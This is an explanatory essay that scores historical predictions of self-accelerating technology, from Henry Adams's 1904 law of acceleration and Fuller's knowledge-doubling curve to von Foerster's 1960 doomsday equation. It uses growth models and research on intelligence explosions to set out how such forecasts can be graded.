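# Past predictions of runaway self-accelerating technology and how they fared

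## What a forecast of runaway technology claims, and how to score one

A forecast of runaway technology is a prediction that some technology will speed up its own improvement, so that progress accelerates until people can no longer keep up. Writers have made such forecasts since about 1900. They have expected the acceleration to come from accumulated knowledge, growing populations, automatic factories, molecular machines that copy themselves, or the "ultraintelligent machine" of the British mathematician I. J. Good, which would surpass people at every intellectual task, including designing machines. The current version concerns AI systems that do AI research.

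All of these forecasts claim that progress will be self-accelerating as well as fast, and computer chips show the difference. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, a regularity known as Moore's law. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) puts the growth at around 35% a year, steady for nearly half a century. Few technologies have improved so quickly. But the growth rate did not rise, and it held steady only because the industry kept adding researchers. By the time of the study, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

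In a runaway forecast, the technology itself supplies that extra effort. Better machines help build still better machines. This is a feedback loop, a process whose output helps produce more of the same output. Progress runs away if the loop is strong enough to keep raising the growth rate.

### The growth equation

Modellers often write the loop in one line:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the level of the technology on some measure, such as computations per dollar, and dA/dt is how much A gains per year. The constant k sets the overall speed, and the exponent r sets how strongly the current level of A contributes to its further growth. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(r−1). As A rises, this rate falls if r is below 1, stays constant if r equals 1, and rises if r is above 1.

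Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.1, so that in every case the technology begins by growing at 10% a year.

| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years | Growth goes on, at an ever lower percentage rate |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | Exponential growth |
| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years | A passes every finite level before year 10 |

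In the top row, where r is 0.5, the feedback loop is real, since better technology brings larger yearly gains, but there is no runaway. A forecast of runaway technology therefore needs more than evidence that the technology helps to improve itself.

In the bottom row growth is super-exponential, meaning the percentage rate rises and the doubling time shrinks. Because each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many of them fit into ten years (5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on), and the formula reaches infinity in year 10, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real quantity to become infinite. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), a paper on the timing of such explosions, reports that the modellers whose work it builds on treat the infinity as the point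 where their model breaks down. The formula has to fail before that date, but it may describe a steep stretch of progress well until it does, just as an exponential describes bacterial growth well until the food runs low.

### Diminishing returns to research

The main force holding r down is diminishing returns to research, meaning that each improvement tends to need more research effort than the last. Bloom and colleagues measured this using research productivity, which they calculated by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. Research productivity fell by about 6.8% a year for chips and about 5% a year for seed yields. For the US economy as a whole, it has fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, while research effort rose by a factor of 23.

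Some economists dispute that ideas themselves have become scarcer. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input rose, while firms' growth, after allowing for their patents, declined. This conflicts less with the finding of Bloom and colleagues than the two papers' titles suggest, because Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a fixed percentage improvement and concede that their title should perhaps have been about exponential growth. A feedback loop depends on improvement per unit of effort, so more patents do not help sustain it if they yield less growth.

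A runaway is still possible when research productivity is falling. In a standard model that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, yearly gains in technology are proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β), where L is the amount of research labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating each other's work, while β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. As long as L consists of people, a positive β means that a fixed research staff cannot sustain even exponential growth. But if the technology does the research itself, L grows in step with A, and Ord shows that the model reduces to the simple growth equation with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is then super-exponential whenever λ is larger than β. With λ at 0.8, for example, a β of 0.5 gives an r of 1.3 and a runaway, and a β of 1.2 gives an r of 0.6 and a slowdown.

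Historical growth rates give a rough comparison of the two exponents. In this model, when technology and research labour both grow at steady rates, the ratio of the first rate to the second equals λ/β. The conventional test, which Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes for AI algorithms, is therefore whether quality has grown faster than the research inputs behind it. Chips pass easily, because their density grew at about 35% a year, while figures from Bloom and colleagues imply that research effort grew at about 7%. These numbers are also evidence of diminishing returns, but they would have pointed to an explosion if denser chips could have replaced chip engineers one for one.

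People did the research, so research was the missing step in that loop, a part of the predicted process that the technology did not perform itself. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) states the general condition for an economy with several research sectors, where growth becomes explosive if the feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns.

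### Generation time

In the growth equation, every improvement feeds back immediately. Real feedback takes time, because someone or something has to design the better machine, build it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time, and his paper shows how much it matters.

With k at 1, r at 2 and A starting at 1, the equation reaches infinity after exactly one year if it runs continuously. If each turn of the loop instead takes a full year and adds A² to the total, A is 2 after one year, then 6, 42 and 1,806 in the following years, and above three million after five. This growth is super-exponential, but with a fixed generation time A cannot reach infinity by any date, however productive each turn becomes, because the loop has turned a finite number of times and each turn has added a finite amount. The same is true if turns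 get shorter but never drop below some minimum length.

Ord proves that a singularity requires two conditions at once:

- The turns must shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. Turns of half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on all fit within one year. Turns of one year, a half, a third, a quarter and so on do not, since their total grows past any limit.
- Capability must grow without any ceiling. This is undemanding as far as the size of each gain goes: adding the same fixed amount on every turn is enough.

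Exceeding one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. He says that, among the loops that could improve AI, a new generation of chip-printing technology takes decades, a better way of training a model takes months, and a rewrite of the software wrapped around a model takes seconds. The fast loops affect only a small part of what makes AI systems better at research, so he expects their gains to run out early if the slower parts don't improve.

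In his more plausible path, the growth rate climbs while automation shortens the generation time, then settles at a faster but steady exponential, and finally falls as capability nears a ceiling. Even if automated research only ran the old curve ten times faster, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

Ord argues that no finite run of data can confirm or exclude a singularity without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. If monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and continued in that pattern, A would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and would never reach a singularity, although the early data would look like the approach to one. Asking whether the singularity arrived is therefore a poor way to judge an old forecast, and the steps of the loop are easier to check.

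### Three separate scores

A runaway forecast bundles together claims that can fail independently, so a fair grade has three parts.

The date score compares the year or range the forecaster gave with when the named event happened, if it did. The mechanism score marks each step of the loop as a hit, a partial hit, a miss or still open. A step is a hit only if the cause named in the forecast produced it, and a partial hit if the technology did some of it and people had to do the rest. The size score compares the speed-up the forecaster expected with the actual speed-up, on a stated measure. The measure needs stating because it can change how progress appears. Ord points out that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo ratings, the usual scale of playing strength, but that the same record is exponential when expressed as the odds of beating a fixed opponent.

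A forecast can score differently on date, size and mechanism, as an invented case shows. In 1900 a lensmaker forecasts that microscopes will be a hundred times sharper by 1930. She expects sharper microscopes to reveal finer flaws in glass, self-guiding machines to polish the flaws away, and the better glass to make still sharper microscopes. By 1930 microscopes are only twice as sharp, and by 1950 they are five times as sharp as in 1900. Every workshop by then inspects its lenses under a microscope and makes better microscopes as a result, but skilled workers still guide all the polishing. She got the date wrong and greatly overestimated the gain. On mechanism, she was right about two of the three steps but wrong that machines would guide the polishing.

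A rival forecasts in 1900 that microscopes will be only twice as sharp by 1930, because their glass will be made from purer sand. Sharpness does double by 1930, but through more careful polishing, and the sand is no purer. His forecast counts as a hit on date and size and a miss on mechanism.

An investor in 1950 who has just seen the first self-guiding polishing machine would learn much more from the lensmaker's forecast than from her rival's, because her loop lacked that part. A single right-or-wrong grade would still put the rival well ahead. How much her missed date should count against the loop depends on how firmly the loop implied the date.

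### Why old forecasts are hard to grade

Real forecasts seldom include explicit steps and numbers like these. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from it.

Vague wording is one reason past forecasts are hard to score. Anyone with the measurements can check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. But a 1964 forecast said automation would advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and Muehlhauser asks whether that would include a chess program, or a machine that did well on IQ tests and could do nothing else.

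Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities. Getting half of one's predictions right is a good result for someone who gave each a 50% chance, but a bad one for someone who gave each 90%. There was usually no baseline either, meaning a simple rival method that would show how hard the questions were. A forecaster can build a good record by making only easy predictions, such as that world population will stay above five billion. For runaway technology, the obvious baseline is to assume the existing trend will continue. Someone who predicted in 1970 that chips would be much better by 1990 was right, but extending the trend would have worked as well, so the success isn't evidence of a feedback loop.

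Graders can also misread what a forecast claimed. Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker for which Muehlhauser wrote his review, commissioned a study that treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The study marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972. Scoring a forecast by its date makes sense only if the forecaster was predicting when something would first happen.

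Some later work avoids most of these faults. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored numerical forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. At 10 and 25 years, specialists on nuclear proliferation clearly beat both a rule of predicting no change and a rule of predicting the average rate of change. Specialists on borders and secession did no better than other forecasters. The samples were tiny, with four proliferation specialists in 1988 and eleven in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose things that change slowly and rarely, so the result may not carry over to forecasts of runaway technology, which predict that an established pattern will break.

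Technology forecasts with stated probabilities are more recent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 questions from a 2022 tournament, on which individual participants failed to beat simple extrapolation of the current trend. They underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Domain experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, had given it 2.3%. A grader who looks only for excessive optimism will overlook underestimates like these.

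The word "singularity" entered this subject through a remark that nobody can grade. In *John von Neumann*, a tribute published the year after the mathematician died, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology. It seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human life could not go on as before. Ulam's paraphrase contains no date and no account of what would speed up what. In the same tribute, Ulam could grade von Neumann's political forecasts because events had settled them. He judged most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War amazingly correct and his post-war fear of another imminent calamity wrong.

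In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) quoted von Neumann's remark and thought it referred to ordinary progress rather than the creation of superhuman minds. Vinge's own forecast can be graded because it named a cause, greater-than-human intelligence, and gave dates. He wrote that he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

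## Henry Adams's law of acceleration and Buckminster Fuller's knowledge-doubling curve

More than eighty years before Vinge, the American historian Henry Adams tried to work out when accelerating progress would carry human thought to its limit. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, count him among the overlooked forerunners of singularity thinking. Adams had no scientific training, but he showed his working, so readers can tell his measurements from his guesses.

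### From coal to a law of mind

Adams set out his "Law of Acceleration" in a chapter of his autobiography dated 1904, reprinted on the archive page for Yale Union's *In Comparison*. He used coal to measure progress and wrote that world coal output had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900 "in the form of utilized power". He was counting the work people got out of coal rather than the tonnage, and he estimated that a ton yielded three or four times as much power in 1900 as in 1840.

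The figure holds up fairly well. Vaclav Smil's historical estimates in *Energy Transitions* (2017) show the energy content of the world's coal growing about sixteenfold over those sixty years, which is four doublings. Multiplying that by Adams's gain in efficiency gives a 48- to 64-fold increase in useful power, compared with 64-fold for six doublings. Adams also tried the rule on ocean steamers. A passenger in 1905 could cross the Atlantic on a 30,000-horsepower ship, and halving that every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough.

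Adams had much less evidence for the rest of his argument. He had no figures for the intensity of heat that industry could command, so he borrowed the ten-year ratio from coal. He carried the same ratio back to 1820, where he admitted that "the statistician failed". For the eighteenth century he suggested a doubling time of 25 or 50 years, remarking that theory allowed any assumption, and he tentatively ran a uniform rate back to 1400. He also offered a "formula of squares" as a law of mind, in which the pull of nature's forces on human thought in one century is the square of the pull in the century before. He wrote that any other formula would do as well, but this one was simple and convenient.

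Coal output that doubles every ten years grows exponentially, multiplying by 1,024 every century. Adams's formula of squares gives super-exponential growth, in which a quantity that starts at 2 goes to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536. Progress had certainly been slower before 1800 than after it, so Adams had some reason to think that the growth rate had risen, but he had no measurement showing that growth followed the formula of squares.

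Adams used images of comets and magnets to describe a feedback loop. In his account, natural forces such as steam and electricity attract minds, the minds capture more forces, and each captured force adds to the attraction. As evidence, he said that the number of people pursuing such forces had grown from a few scores or hundreds in 1838 to many thousands in 1905, which he called the truest measure of the attraction. He was right about that part of the mechanism. New technology kept drawing people into research, and the growth in US research effort that Bloom and colleagues measured is a continuation of the same trend. But people still did the research, so the loop could speed up only as fast as societies trained and paid them.

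Adams predicted that every American who lived into the year 2000 "would know how to control unlimited power". Had useful power doubled every ten years, as he assumed, it would have grown about a thousandfold over the twentieth century. On Smil's estimates, the world's total energy use grew roughly tenfold, and coal use only about fivefold. Even if machines again became four times as efficient, useful power would have grown about fortyfold, which is between five and six doublings instead of ten. Adams had once hoped for even more, and sooner; Engelsberg Ideas' *Is energy the god of progress?* describes him in front of the dynamos at the Chicago World's Fair of 1893, anticipating "infinite costless energy within a generation".

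### The rule of phase

Five years after the coal chapter, Adams tried to work out a timetable for the acceleration in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay dated January 1909 and published after his death in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919). He took the idea of phases from physical chemistry. Water changes abruptly from ice to liquid to steam at critical points, and Adams supposed that human thought, treated as a substance, changes in a similar way.

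Adams began with a Religious Phase that ran from prehistory to about 1600. Galileo, Bacon and Descartes then opened a Mechanical Phase. An Electric Phase would follow, and then an Ethereal Phase, named after the ether, the invisible medium that physicists of the time thought carried light. Adams proposed that the average speed of thought in each phase was the square of the speed in the one before. He illustrated this with the numbers 6, 36 and 1,296, assigning 36 to the Religious Phase and 1,296 to the Mechanical.

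Adams applied the rule in reverse to the lengths of the phases, so that each phase's length in years is the square root of the one before. If the Mechanical Phase took 300 years, the Religious Phase before it took 300 squared, or 90,000. Adams thought this might not exactly suit a physicist, though elsewhere in the essay he wrote that few anthropologists would accept less than 100,000 years for the age of human thought. The Electric Phase would last the square root of 300, or 17.3 years, which Adams rounded to seventeen and a half, putting its end in 1917. The Ethereal Phase would last the square root of that, a little over four years, and "bring Thought to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921".

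Adams then considered that a physicist might want to extend the Mechanical Phase by another hundred years, until 2000. In that case, he wrote, the Ethereal Phase would last until about 2025. He did not print the steps, but adding 20 years to 2000, then about four and a half more, gives roughly that date. The essay also mentions a third possibility, that the Mechanical Phase had ended around 1870 with the invention of the dynamo, but Adams never worked out the resulting dates.

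| Mechanical Phase | Its length | Electric Phase | Ethereal Phase | End of the series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1600–1870 | 270 years | 16.4 years | 4.1 years | 1890 |
| 1600–1900 | 300 years | 17.3 years | 4.2 years | 1921 |
| 1600–2000 | 400 years | 20 years | 4.5 years | 2024 |

In the first row, thought reaches its limit nineteen years before Adams finished the essay. The last two phases add between 20 and 25 years in every case, so the forecast date depends almost entirely on the year chosen for the end of the Mechanical Phase.

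A worse fault of Adams's square-root rule is that its results depend on the unit of time, which could not be true of a real regularity in history. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so the Electric Phase lasts 60 months, or five years. The next phase lasts less than eight months, and the series ends in 1905. In centuries, 300 years is 3, and the square root of 3 is 1.73, so the Electric Phase lasts 173 years and the series ends around 2205.

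The rule also doesn't lead to a singularity, because it fails Ord's condition that infinitely many turns must fit into a finite time. Repeated square roots of 300 run 17.3, 4.2, 2.0, 1.4, 1.2 and so on towards 1, so each later phase would last about a year, and infinitely many of them would take forever. Adams ended his series in 1921 because he had no more phases to name.

### Scoring 1921 and 2025

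Thought did not reach its limit in 1921. Physicists also gave up the ether, which gave the Ethereal Phase its name, in the years after Einstein's 1905 paper on relativity.

Adams's later date, 2025, fell during very rapid progress in AI, but his calculation was based on electricity, ether and pure mathematics, and did not involve thinking machines. Fisher and Severini write that he expected technological progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by or before that year. In the essay, however, those words describe the twentieth century as a whole, and the 2025 date belongs to a separate calculation about the end of the Ethereal Phase. Adams thought this phase might be followed by an indefinitely long stationary period, of the kind John Stuart Mill had foreseen, or that people might gain control of cosmic forces, with consequences as surprising as water turning to vapour. Because his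 forecast allowed for both stagnation and an explosion, it does not deserve much credit for predicting either.

Only three of the quantities Adams named were measurable: coal power, horsepower, and the number of people doing research. The variables in the phase rule itself were the attraction, acceleration and volume of thought. He gave no unit for any of them and left physicists to assign the values. He was also more candid than most of his successors, saying that he was guessing "merely for the amusement of guessing".

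### What Fuller charted

The best-known successor to Adams's curve is named after Buckminster Fuller, the American designer who popularised the geodesic dome. In the usual version, given in the blog post *Knowledge Doubling Every 12 Months, Soon to be Every 12 Hours* (2015), Fuller noticed that human knowledge doubled about every century until 1900 and was doubling every 25 years by the end of the Second World War. Learning Guild's *Marc My Words* dates his "knowledge-doubling curve" to 1982.

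In *Critical Path* (1981), Fuller explains his forecasting method with a different curve, which plots the dates at which chemists isolated the chemical elements. He drew the first version in 1942, choosing the elements because he wanted a single family of purely scientific events that nobody could miscount. Its title begins *Profile of the Industrial Revolution*. The chart starts with nine elements known since antiquity, adds arsenic in 1250, and has room for dates up to 2010. Fuller read it as showing acceleration, with slowdowns during wars.

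The chronology at the back of his own book supports this only up to the early nineteenth century. By its dates, chemists knew 12 elements in 1670, 24 in 1778 and 48 in 1817. The first doubling took 108 years and the second 39, but the next, to 96, took about 130 years, until the middle of the twentieth century. The list of elements is short and definite, which makes it convenient to count but also meant that the count was bound to slow.

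Fuller overlaid the first series with a second, the time people needed to travel round the world. A wooden sailing ship took two years, a steamship two months, an aluminium aeroplane two weeks and a rocket little more than an hour. The gaps between these inventions had also shrunk, from 350 years to about 65 and then about 30. He concluded that by 1985 people would be circling the Earth as scanned radio signals, or by some other method just as hard to foresee. This did not happen. Each vehicle worked on different principles from the last, and four examples gave no reason to expect a fifth.

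### The 12-hour and 73-day figures

Later writers have kept adding figures to the knowledge curve. The 2015 post gives doubling times of two years for nanotechnology knowledge, 18 months for clinical knowledge and 13 months for human knowledge on average. It credits IBM with predicting that the "internet of things" will cut the doubling time to 12 hours. The text was already circulating by then. Futurist Gerd's *Some pretty amazing stats here (even though this is from 2013)* traces it to the website Industry Tap. Learning Guild gives the IBM figure as 11 to 12 hours by 2020. It concedes that the figure's precision is hard to tell but calls the trend "incontrovertible".

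The IBM figure probably goes back to a 2006 white paper on data storage, *The Toxic Terabyte*, which projected that the world's "information base" would be doubling every 11 hours by 2010. People who later repeated the figure applied it to knowledge instead of stored data and changed the date to 2020.

Data could not have doubled every 12 hours either, at least not for long. Starting from a single bit, the total would pass the number of atoms in the observable universe, about 10 to the power of 80, in a little over four months.

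The medical version of the doubling curve comes from Densen's *Challenges and Opportunities Facing Medical Education* (2011). It estimated the doubling time of medical knowledge at 50 years in 1950, 7 years in 1980 and 3.5 years in 2010, and projected 73 days for 2020, but gave no count to support these figures. Doubling every 73 days means growing 32-fold in a year. PubMed, the main index of medical papers, held roughly 30 million records in 2020 and was adding one to two million a year, or about 5%.

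The doubling times in the popular knowledge-doubling curve range from a century, for the period before 1900, to 12 hours, and none comes with an explanation of what was counted.

### What the counts of papers show

The historian Derek de Solla Price made the classic careful count of scientific publications in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). He found that the numbers of journals, papers and scientists had each grown roughly exponentially over some three centuries, doubling about every 10 to 15 years depending on how strictly he chose what to include.

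Price did not expect science's exponential growth to last, because science was growing much faster than the population that supplied the scientists. Another hundredfold increase, he joked, would leave two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog. Growth therefore had to level off, following an S-curve, and he suspected that science had passed the curve's midpoint, probably in the 1940s or 1950s.

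In *Growth Rates of Modern Science*, Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2021) fitted growth curves to four large publication databases reaching back to the beginnings of modern science. They found average growth of 4.1% a year, a doubling time of 17.3 years. Curves with four or five segments, each with its own rate, fitted best, and the breaks coincided with events such as industrialisation and the Second World War. Bornmann and Mutz (2015) had earlier found much faster growth of 8 to 9% a year for the decades after the war. But they counted the works that modern papers cite, which left out older papers that are no longer cited and so undercounted earlier publications.

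Price clearly placed the midpoint too early. A symmetrical S-curve can at most double after its midpoint, but even at 4.1% a year the output of papers would have grown about elevenfold in the sixty years after his book. His underlying argument has held up better than his date. Growth continued because many more countries, above all China, built large research systems, and that source of new researchers has limits too.

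More recent counts show growth that is, if anything, faster. Hanson, Gómez Barreiro and colleagues (2024), in *The Strain on Scientific Publishing*, found 47% more indexed articles in 2022 than in 2016, which implies a doubling time of just under 11 years. The number of working scientists grew far less. AI has since added to the output. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, estimated that researchers who started using these models posted about a third more manuscripts on one large preprint server and over 50% more on two others.

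Even the fastest of these rates is far below the 90% a year that a doubling every 13 months would require. A count of papers also probably overstates the growth of knowledge. Two papers may report the same finding, a later paper may refute an earlier one, and a researcher under pressure to publish can split one result into three. Price himself thought that the number of scientists rises roughly as the square of the number of good ones. If so, when the whole profession doubles every 15 years, the number of good scientists doubles only every 30. Fortunato, Bergstrom and colleagues (2018) report in *Science of Science* that publications have grown exponentially, while the range of distinct ideas, judged from the phrases in titles and abstracts, has grown only linearly. Phrases are a crude measure of ideas, but the gap between the two curves is large.

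Kusumegi and colleagues' result is a problem for any future version of the curve, because if software makes manuscripts easier to write, the number of papers will grow faster whether or not discovery does.

### Why the curves broke

Adams's ten-year doubling described sixty years of data well, but he could not tell from it that the growth would end. The curve combined the growth in coal mined with the growth in the work engineers got out of each ton. Efficiency supplied nearly two of the six doublings, and it was already approaching a fixed limit, since no engine can turn more than all of its heat into work. The best steam engines of 1900 converted around a fifth, which left room for little more than two further doublings. Any other growth would have had to come from burning more fuel, and therefore from customers willing to pay for it.

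A forecaster in 1904 who had separated the two could have foreseen at least part of the slowdown. Adams had the efficiency figure but combined it with the total. Price did better, despite getting the date wrong, because he asked who would do all the science. "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026," the 1960 paper on population growth, included population in its formula.

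## The 1960 equation in which people and technology feed each other

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois, wrote *Doomsday* (1960) with Mora and Amiot. They argued that a larger human population is better at keeping itself alive and therefore grows faster. They fitted this idea to nearly two thousand years of population estimates, and the resulting formula gave an infinite population in 2026.

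### People as a coalition against nature

Biologists usually expect crowding to slow population growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for the same food, so growth per fly falls as their numbers rise until the population levels off. Von Foerster and colleagues thought this might not hold for creatures that communicate, because they can form coalitions. In the extreme case, humanity would act as a single player in a game against nature, and every new member could make the coalition more effective. The researchers cited the growth of cities and of mass communication as signs that this was happening.

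In this feedback loop, more people form a stronger coalition, which develops better technology and living conditions. These lead to more births or fewer deaths, so the population grows further. The equations represent technology only through the assumption that the growth rate rises with the number of people.

The derivation starts with N people and a "productivity" a, meaning births minus deaths per person per year:

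dN/dt = aN

If a is constant, growth is exponential. Von Foerster and colleagues instead let it rise with population, as a = a₀N^(1/k), and left the data to settle the constants a₀ and k. (This k is an exponent, unrelated to the speed constant in the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r.) Substituting gives

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

Dividing both sides by N^(1 + 1/k) and integrating over time gives

kN^(−1/k) = a₀(t₀ − t)

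where t₀ absorbs the constant of integration. Solving for N then produces the published formula:

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, with K = (k/a₀)^k

The formula has a finite-time singularity at t₀.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" fitted the equation to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The best-fitting values were t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years, K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹ and k = 0.990 ± 0.009. The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve.

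With k so close to 1, this is almost exactly the growth equation with r = 2, and the percentage growth rate is k divided by the number of years left until t₀. Von Foerster and colleagues had supposed that productivity would depend only weakly on population, but their fit made the percentage growth rate directly proportional to the number of people. In a teaching exercise on this "coalition model", Smith and Moore ask students whether the dependence was really small.

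### How much the fit proved

Von Foerster and colleagues were proud of how stable their doomsday date was. They calculated that, using the population figures of the time, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Their own extrapolation went only 4% beyond the last data point.

That 4% is a share of calendar time, which is a poor measure of how much growth remains on a super-exponential curve. By their formula, population doubled about five times between the year 0 and 1960, and would double infinitely many times in the remaining 66 years.

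The long record was also weaker evidence than it looked. The formula gives about 95 million people for the year 0, but Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, cite an estimate of about 300 million for two thousand years ago. They also warn that demographers use some statistical model to produce the figures for past centuries, so part of the smoothness may come from the estimating. The formula also puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago. The 1960 paper reported this result and noted that it was far beyond any astronomer's age for the universe.

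The exact day was a joke: 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. The fitted value of 2026.87 does fall on about that day, but a margin of five and a half years either way makes the day meaningless. Von Foerster also did not expect an infinite population. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) explained that he was using the equation to get attention for population control. The subtitle of von Foerster's paper makes the forecast conditional on population growing "as it has grown in the last two millenia".

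Friday, 13 November 2026 has now passed, with about 8.3 billion people alive.

### Ahead of schedule, then far behind

Comparing the formula's earlier values with population counts is a fairer test than looking only at its final day. Keyfitz (1977) wrote in *Population of the World and Its Regions, 1975-2050* that the world was just passing 4 billion people in 1976. *How Many People Can Earth Hold?* (Cohen, 1992) gives the UN's total for 1990, and *World Population (2024 and historical)* (2024) lists mid-year estimates from 2000 on.

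| Mid-year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Yearly growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | about 4.0 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.8% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 | 6.0% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 | 15.5% |

For three decades the world had more people than the doomsday formula predicted. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two follow-ups in *Science*, James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that population was still ahead of the formula in 1994. With the published constants, the formula's prediction overtakes the actual population at about that time. By 2020 the prediction was more than three times the actual population.

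Umpleby's title was accurate, but population's lead over the formula was already shrinking. Johansen and Sornette date the fourth billion to 1974, when population was about 12% above the formula, and the fifth to 1987, when it was about 6% above. Between those years, population grew by about 1.7% a year, while the formula's growth rate rose from 1.9% to 2.5%.

The growth rate stopped rising soon after the paper came out. Statistics Times' *World population* puts its peak at 2.28% in 1963, while Johansen and Sornette put it at 2.1% in 1970. On either date, the acceleration ended more than twenty years before the total population fell below the curve. Population was already above the formula in 1960, at 3 billion against a calculated 2.8 billion, so comparing totals did not reveal the change for a generation. The loop had to be checked against the growth rate, because it predicted that the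 rate would keep rising.

### The step that failed

Technology kept more people alive but stopped leading them to have more children, and the loop depended on both. As countries grew richer, fewer children died, girls stayed in school longer, and raising each child cost more, so parents chose smaller families. Demographers call this fall in death rates, followed by a fall in birth rates, the demographic transition. Technology also made it easier to limit family size. The United States approved the first contraceptive pill in 1960, the year the doomsday paper appeared.

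Von Foerster and colleagues wanted a control mechanism, which they named a "peoplo-stat", to bring the average family down to just above two children. The world has come close to that target. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* gives a global average of 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. Some governments pushed for smaller families, China most forcefully with its one-child policy, but fertility also fell in many countries that never limited family size.

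Wealth and education no longer explain all of the decline. A Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究* (2026), describes a paper published that August by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who found that births in recent decades have increasingly fallen among poorer and less educated people too. They estimate that world fertility may have dropped below the replacement level in 2026, for the first time in history. If they are right, the countries that demographers expected to keep supplying population growth are dropping out of the feedback between population and technology before they become rich.

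The formula could not have lasted even if parents had wanted as many children as possible. It required the population to grow 15.5% in 2020. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the population, so well over half of them would have had to give birth that year, even if nobody died. The equation also left out a biological limit on the loop's speed, since a new person needs some twenty years to grow up before adding either children or ideas.

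### Scoring the singularity and "adequate technology"

The predicted singularity is wrong in both date and size. The paper's margin of error extends to mid-2032, but moving t₀ to that date, with the other values unchanged, still gives 15 billion people for 2020, which is far too high. However, the paper was a warning about what would happen if the pattern continued, and it expressed the hope that the pattern would not.

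The paper's forecast about food did much better. Pessimists in 1960 expected population to outrun the food supply, but von Foerster and colleagues wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve. They argued that people had always developed the technology to feed themselves, or else had "produced the appropriate population" to master their technological tasks. They called this the principle of "adequate technology" and expected it to hold for at least three more generations, until about the 2030s.

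World population has nearly tripled since then, and the food available per person has risen by roughly a third. Several hundred million people still go hungry, mainly because of poverty and war rather than a worldwide shortage. The claim that technology would keep up with population has therefore held so far. The other half of the principle, that population would keep up with technology, was right about the past but wrong about the decades after the 1960s.

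The first step of the loop, from more people to better technology, is harder to judge from population totals. The formula has no separate variable for technology, so it cannot show whether population growth was driving technology or the reverse.

### A re-fit with a peak in 2030

Yakovenko repeated the exercise with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He plotted the inverse of population, 1/N, against time. If N is proportional to 1/(t₀ − t), the plot is a straight line falling to zero, so any departure from it is easy to see.

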